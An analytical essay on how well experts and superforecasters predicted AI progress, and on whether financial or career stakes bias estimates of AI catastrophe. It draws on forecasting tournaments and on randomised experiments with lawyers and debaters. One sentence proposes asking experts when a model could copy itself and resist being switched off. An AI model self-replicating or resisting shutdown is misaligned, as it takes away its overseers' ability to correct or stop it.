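Other forecasts of AI fit the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters forecast scores that were far too low. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

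In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He reports that his own forecasts were mostly too slow.

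Todd found that the heads of AI companies, who have the largest financial stakes, were a little too optimistic, but that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months. This is his most awkward finding for the baseline argument, because the group with the most at stake predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, who were the most neutral. The company heads had inside information as well as a motive to exaggerate.

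### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The Mathematical Olympiad shows how much one surprise should count. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the outcome was 1, and the Brier scores were

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. They look fairly similar because a Brier score can't exceed 1, and both groups came close to that limit.

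A likelihood ratio gives a clearer comparison. It divides the probability that one group gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave:

8.6% / 2.3% = 3.7

Under Bayes' rule, a reader who initially thought either group equally likely to understand AI progress better should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or about 79% to 21%. This evidence is useful, but a reader who initially had a strong preference for the superforecasters could reasonably still prefer them.

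The four AI questions aren't independent, because all of them depended largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore be incorrect.

Suppose all four results would happen if AI progress was fast, and none would happen if it was slow. If the experts gave fast progress a 10% chance and the superforecasters gave it 3%, they gave the four results together those same chances. The correct ratio is therefore 10 to 3, or about 3.3 to 1. Multiplying together a separate ratio for each result would give about 123 to 1, because it would count the same surprise four times.

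The same problem affects Todd's longer list. A good forecaster should expect to be wrong about one in twenty of the things she calls 95% certain, and if twenty questions depend on the same trend, she may be wrong about most of them at once. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that some forecasting specialists don't think there is a problem to explain. But he notes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and Steinhardt's experiment began before the XPT. By the third or fourth year, a forecaster should have noticed that she usually underestimated AI.

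Superforecasters seem to have noticed their past errors. In LEAP's 2026 surveys, they expected highly capable AI about as soon as the experts did. Those errors are therefore a better reason to distrust the XPT's 2022 figures than to distrust superforecasters' current forecasts.

### The Millennium Prize question

One of LEAP's questions looks like an even better test. In August and September 2025, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

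| By | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. For 2030, the medians were 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts.

AI then solved two of the problems in 2026. The first, in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution passed a formal check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof in November that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several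 independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Everyone seems to have been far too pessimistic, but the question's rules for what counts as a solution make the forecasts hard to judge. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. If AI only assisted, a panel of five mathematicians would also have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

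A proof from late 2026 can't satisfy the two-year rule before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI has already solved two of the problems. The 2030 question could resolve as "yes", but Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. The Clay institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and a similar delay would push recognition of both proofs past the 2030 deadline.

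Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 only a 2% chance. If the question resolves as expected, his Brier score will be a nearly perfect 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a correct solution by then, and both had given the same answers, he would have scored 0.96, worse than the expert's 0.81. His low forecast shows that he read the rules carefully, so we can't infer from it how capable he expected AI to be. Many others who gave low forecasts also mentioned the rule.

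The question doesn't help compare experts with superforecasters. Their median forecasts for 2030 were nearly identical, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 however the question resolves.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI researchers did no better, despite knowing the field. Todd cites a result from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published online in September 2026. The median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, nearly three decades too late.

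### Accuracy about progress and estimates of danger

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-run estimates of risk, and every correlation was close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones, so the results don't support the conclusion that the experts' estimates of extinction are better too.

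This also weakens an argument for the lower estimates, which is that participants who were better at predicting one another's forecasts tended to give them. Participants who were better at predicting events did not tend to give lower estimates.

A weak link might still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, a few dozen questions measure skill only roughly, and most of the questions weren't about AI. But there is no sign of a link strong enough to justify choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

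Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would not raise their estimates to the experts' level either. Even when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times as high. The remaining gap comes from what people expect powerful AI to do, and an Olympiad medal is little evidence about that.

Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what governments, companies and the public do. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who forecast AI well earned their reputations on technical questions and have done worse on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote before he joined OpenAI. Most of its technical predictions came true, including chatbots that write out their reasoning, but most of its political ones did not. An expert who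 correctly predicted what AI can do may therefore be no better than a superforecaster at predicting whether a government would shut down a dangerous system.

More resolved questions will be of limited help in judging which group forecasts better. The XPT also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% / 91%).

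For extinction, the problem is worse. If humanity survives to 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by

99.62% / 97% = 1.03

to 1. Even the answer to the question itself would leave someone who survived to read it almost as unsure as before about which group had given the better estimate.

### One estimate among several

The case for taking superforecasters seriously is much stronger than the case for treating them as a neutral baseline. They have weaker ties to AI companies and safety organisations than most people who study the subject, and they read questions carefully, as Mayland did when he discovered the two-year rule. Their median forecast is also better than the typical individual's. In the XPT, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

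A reader who takes the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as her baseline stays there if she finds no conclusive argument against it. If she instead gives equal weight to the superforecasters and the AI experts, the ordinary average of their medians is 1.7%, and the average on a logarithmic scale is 1.1%. Either way, her estimate is around three or four times the baseline, without anyone having to prove the superforecasters wrong.

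Other candidates for a neutral baseline also have problems. Experts in other fields have no career in AI, but the XPT's nuclear and biological specialists had professional reasons to take catastrophes seriously, and their estimates were closer to the AI experts'. Civil engineers or actuaries chosen at random would have weaker connections to the subject, but they would need weeks of briefing, and whoever briefed them could easily influence their estimates.

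Large crowds are another possible baseline. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Prediction markets also have a problem with extinction, because a trader who expects it has no reason to bet on it.

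AI forecasters have no salary or friendships that depend on their forecasts. But the companies that build them have stakes, and the systems learn from human writing, including its biases. Alexander points out that they have also underestimated AI progress, as the human forecasters have. When he asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by technical checks on data centres, they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander, whose movement has put a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for them. He admitted that this looked bad coming from someone who urges others to trust AI forecasts. He may be right about the treaty, but the same reasoning would let anyone ignore a neutral forecaster on the questions where they have the most at stake.

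The most neutral forecasts in the XPT's results came from a rule that assumes nothing changes, so no one's stake could influence them. Individual participants were no more accurate than the rule. It also implies that the probability of human extinction is zero in any century, from any cause.

Superforecasters may be more useful on parts of the question than on the whole. They have good records of forecasting elections, wars and interest rates, while AI experts have done better at predicting what AI will be able to do. A forecasting project could therefore ask AI experts when a model will be able to copy itself and resist being switched off, and ask superforecasters how governments would respond in the following year. These questions are closer to the ones each group has forecast well. Someone would still have to estimate how likely such a system is to kill people if the response fails, and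 neither group has a record on that.

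## Can the effect of a stake be separated from the beliefs that led someone to take it?

Researchers can separate the two, but they have to assign stakes at random or follow people whose stakes change. A survey that asks each person once isn't enough. Randomised experiments show that even an arbitrary stake can change an honest person's judgement within an hour, but they don't show how far real stakes have moved anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe.

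### Why one survey is not enough

If outsiders' opinions stay the same, the gap between a company's employees and outsiders is the sum of two quantities:

gap today = difference before the employees joined + change caused by joining

A one-time survey measures only the total. Suppose employees and outsiders both give a median of 5%, as industry and academic researchers did in the AI Impacts survey. Three different histories could produce that result:

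| Employees before joining | Employees now | Outsiders | Effect of selection | Effect of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | +5 points | −5 points |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | −3 points | +3 points |

At a company like Anthropic, the beliefs quite plausibly came before the stake, because the company attracts people who worry about AI and then gives them shares. Selection could raise employees' estimates while the shares lowered them, and a survey that found no gap between them and other people would miss both effects.

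Adjusting the results for age, gender or field doesn't help much, because researchers still don't know what each person believed before taking the stake. They can ask people to remember, but memories of old opinions tend to drift towards current ones.

Lawyers present the same problem. Their predictions lean towards their own clients, but Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that this is weak evidence of bias because lawyers have some choice over which side to work for.

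### Stakes assigned at random

Spamann assigned law students their roles instead of letting them choose. In his classes, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case, in groups of three. One student represented the government, one represented the trader it had prosecuted, and one acted as judge. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the trader's advocates. The share of judges who predicted this was in between.

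In all but one of the classes, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. The survey was anonymous, and reminding some students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Since none of the students had chosen their side, the roles must have caused the gap. The experiment can't show which side was further from the truth.

An older experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues' *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), also tested whether it matters when people acquire a stake. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each person said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same pages, with a small bonus for coming close. Half of the participants learned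 which side they were on before they read the file, and the other half only after they had given these judgements. Each pair then bargained over real money, at a rate of $1 for every $10,000 in the case.

Learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500, nearly as much as the judge's actual award of $30,560, according to a review of such experiments in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), *Self-Persuasion*. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment, the bias was about half as large. Learning the role first also made settlement less likely, as in the original, but this effect was so much smaller that their statistical analysis favoured no effect. They still considered the replication successful.

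According to Autor, timing matters because people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that also applies to AI, a job should have less effect on someone who worked out an estimate before applying than on someone who first studied the question as an employee.

Schwardmann and colleagues ran an experiment at four international debating competitions, which randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that relevant facts were true and the probability that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

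On average, debaters rated facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and they were 6 points more confident that their side had the stronger case. An hour of debate did not clearly narrow either gap. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 also had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts, but just as biased in their confidence.

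These are the effects in standard deviations, which allow a comparison between experiments that used dollars and percentages:

| Experiment | Judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, 1995 | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Lawsuit, 1995 | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| Lawsuit, 2019 replication | Judge's award | 0.39 |
| Lawsuit, 2019 replication | Fair settlement | 0.65 |
| Debating competitions | Relevant facts | 0.26 |
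| Debating competitions | Strength of own side's case | 0.23 |
| Debating competitions | Donations to related charities | 0.05 (could be chance) |

The debaters already had political opinions, so Schwardmann and colleagues could compare the effect of an assigned side with that of an existing commitment. Agreeing politically with a motion shifted debaters' beliefs about the facts by 4.6 points, less than the assigned side did, but it had a much larger effect on donations. Being randomly assigned a side seems to have changed what debaters thought was true more than which causes they wanted to support. Most of the debaters were fairly liberal, though, so a more varied group might have shown stronger political effects.

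Part of the bias arose because debaters thought of more arguments for their own side. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes a similar problem for an auditor who argues that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed, and who must later judge whether the client will survive. Her own arguments come to mind easily and influence the audit. An AI company's lobbyist or a campaigner who gives talks about extinction might have the same difficulty when estimating the risk of catastrophe for a survey.

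### Can people correct for their side?

In the lawsuit experiment, an exercise removed most of the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked some pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65%. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune.

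The exercise may work less well when people care more. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that, among 468 law students, the exercise reduced bias in the students' predictions of the judge's decision but not in their opinions of what was fair. The paper also cites a study in which it failed with practising lawyers working on actual cases.

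The adversarial collaboration on AI risk was in some ways a much longer version of this exercise, and it did little to bring the two sides' estimates closer. This is weak evidence against the idea that they disagreed because each side had neglected the other's case. But summarising an opponent's arguments is easier than looking for faults in one's own, and people who have invested years in a position may resist both, as the practising lawyers did.

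### Industry funding in medicine

Medical research offers evidence on stakes that are real and last for years, although nobody assigned them at random. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. A risk ratio above 1 means a result was more common in the sponsored studies.

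| Result | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of effectiveness favoured the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Evidence on harms favoured the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If 60% of independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did. The difference is substantial, but smaller than in the study of cancer drugs that Goldman cited, where sponsored studies were about 1.5 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion.

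Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry funding introduces a bias that the usual checks on a study's methods don't detect. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on those checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But selection could also contribute to sponsored studies' favorable results, if companies mainly test the products most likely to work.

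The last row of the table is harder to explain this way. A company that tests only promising drugs should get good results, but its conclusions should still match those results. The lower agreement between results and conclusions therefore looks more like bias in interpretation, although only six papers measured it. The evidence is also getting old, since the searches ended in 2015 and a later journal version by Lundh and colleagues used the same searches.

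### Which step fails for AI?

The experiments are strong evidence that stakes can bias judgement, and many people who estimate AI risk clearly have stakes. This doesn't show that stakes explain the gap between any two groups' estimates, because that depends on how strong the bias is in those groups and whether it raises or lowers their estimates.

Take the XPT, where the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Suppose that one standard deviation in such estimates is a tenfold difference. A bias as large as the debaters' bias about facts (0.26) would multiply an estimate by

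10^0.26 = 1.8

which would explain only a small part of the gap. The average effect in the earlier experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed was 0.87, which would multiply it by 7.4 and explain nearly all of the gap. The experiments are therefore compatible with stakes explaining very little of the disagreement or almost all of it. Most of these effects also compare people pushed in opposite directions, so we should expect a smaller gap between an interested group and a neutral one.

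A person playing the motorcyclist also knows exactly which outcome benefits her, whereas an AI safety researcher with shares in an AI company has reasons to lean both ways. The law students' careers didn't depend on the case, but people who work in AI may have had their stakes for years. That could strengthen the bias through repetition or weaken it through experience.

### Resignations

People's stakes in AI also change outside laboratory experiments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital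 Market Reports.

Departures like these can change a company's average estimate without anyone changing their mind. Imagine a company with 100 employees, of whom 90 put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 10 put it at 40%. The average is

(90 × 5% + 10 × 40%) / 100 = 8.5%

If five of the worried employees resign in protest, it falls to

(90 × 5% + 5 × 40%) / 95 = 6.8%

Anyone who compared surveys from before and after would think the staff had become less worried. If the five then joined a campaign group of 20 people who all said 30%, that group's average would rise to 32%. The gap between the company and the campaigners would grow from 21.5 percentage points to about 25.

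A single resignation matters much less. If the 1,334 employees who answered Anthropic's August poll had averaged 10%, losing one person who said 90% would have lowered the average by only 0.06 percentage points. Protest resignations would noticeably change the average only if many people were leaving quietly for the same reason.

Whether someone resigns may also depend on more than how likely they think a catastrophe is. Coxon said that researchers at the companies see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Two colleagues who both put the risk at 20% could disagree about that argument, so one might resign while the other stays.

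Resigning doesn't make someone neutral either. Former employees may keep their shares, and those who leave with a public warning gain a reputational stake in being right. The bias can also outlast the role. Spamann cites earlier research in which it persisted after people had given up their side, and the debaters' bias about facts was still about 80% as large at the end of the tournament as right after the debates. So if employees' estimates don't change after they leave, that is only weak evidence that their jobs never affected those estimates.

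### The share listing

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Employees who already held equity had the same kind of stake as before, but their shares now had a daily market price and would eventually be easier to sell. If money lowers catastrophe estimates, the listing might have lowered them further by making employees' wealth more visible. Selling shares later should have the opposite effect, because someone who has moved the money elsewhere has less to lose from strict regulation.

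Testing this would require answers from the same employees before and after the listing. Sacher and colleagues' August poll happens to supply a "before" for how capable staff expected AI to become, though not for catastrophe. A second poll would also pick up the effects of other news, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing employees with large and small holdings. If average estimates fell from 12% to 9% among people with many shares and from 12% to 11% among people with few, the difference would be

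(9% − 12%) − (11% − 12%) = −2 percentage points

Even this would not be conclusive. The largest shareholders are probably early recruits, who may react differently to the same news. Employees also knew about the listing in advance, so some of the change could have happened before the first poll.

### Should we trust estimates against interest?

The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He said he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

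People tend to give extra credit to statements like this, because an employee who wanted to protect his shares would presumably have said something more reassuring. That credit should depend on how often employees would say the same thing without believing it. Suppose that half of the employees who privately put the risk above 10% would say so in public, and 2% of those who did not believe it would say the same. Employees who believed the statement would then be 25 times as likely to make it as those who did not. If alarm helped the company, and 20% of the employees who did not believe the statement would make it anyway, that figure would fall to 2.5.

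Alarm could well help Anthropic, which presents itself as the company that takes safety seriously. This explains Hubinger's number better than it explains his admission that the company had no plan for the central problem, which a company that wanted to advertise its caution would have little reason to announce. The admission might still help his own team by strengthening the case for more alignment research.

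So Hubinger probably meant what he said. Selection is a bigger problem when judging whether his estimate is accurate. Anthropic would be unlikely to choose someone who thought the danger negligible to lead its alignment research, so the person in that job is likely to be worried, whether the true risk is 1% or 30%. His opinion is still informative because he knows a great deal about the state of alignment research, but the fact that he works for Anthropic adds little to it.

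Journalists also have more reason to report an insider who fears extinction than one who doesn't, so the published statements are a skewed sample. And anyone who gives Hubinger extra weight for speaking against his employer's interest should do the same for people whose low estimates go against their own interests. One such person, a respondent to Bensinger's 2021 survey who worked on long-term AI risk, put the chance of the outcomes feared in the field at about 2%.

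### Studies that would help

The most useful study would follow people across job changes, starting before they applied. Researchers can't assign careers at random, but AI safety fellowships could choose among borderline applicants by lottery. Suppose these applicants initially put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% on average. Two years later, the average is 20% among those who won a place and 18% among those who didn't, while other AI researchers have stayed at 5%. A survey at that point would find a gap of 15 percentage points between the fellows and other researchers. Of this, 10 points existed before anyone applied, 3 came from a rise that also occurred among the unsuccessful applicants, and only 2 came from the fellowship.

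Those 2 points could still reflect what the fellows learned rather than what they had at stake. Giving the unsuccessful applicants the same reading and lectures would help separate the two effects.

LEAP could also record when its members change employers. If 5% of its 339 experts moved between sectors each year, it would have about 50 moves after three years. That might be enough to detect a large effect, but probably not a modest one, especially if people were moving in both directions.

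Any such study should also record how much equity each person holds, what share of their wealth it makes up, when they can sell it and when they first formed an opinion about AI risk. Babcock and colleagues' 1995 experiment suggests that equity should matter most for people who formed their opinions after acquiring it. Researchers could also ask about an unrelated danger, such as asteroids. If someone's estimate of that risk also changed when they changed jobs, the cause would probably not be a stake in AI.

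Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would measure only how far people adjust their answers for an audience. Spamann's students were biased even though they answered anonymously, so finding no difference between the two would not show that a group was unbiased.

Employees may also doubt that a survey is really anonymous. One solution is to have each person secretly roll a die, answer "yes" if it lands on one, and otherwise say truthfully whether they put the risk above 10%. No single "yes" then reveals anyone's opinion, but if 40% of all the answers are "yes", the share who really put the risk above 10% is about

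(40% − 16.7%) / 83.3% = 28%

The cheapest study would repeat the debating experiment with a motion about AI. Organisers could randomly assign people to argue that AI is or isn't likely to cause human extinction this century, then ask for their own estimates after the debate and again a month later. This would show how much arguing an assigned side can change someone's estimate of that risk, though it would not reproduce the stake of a career or a fortune in shares.
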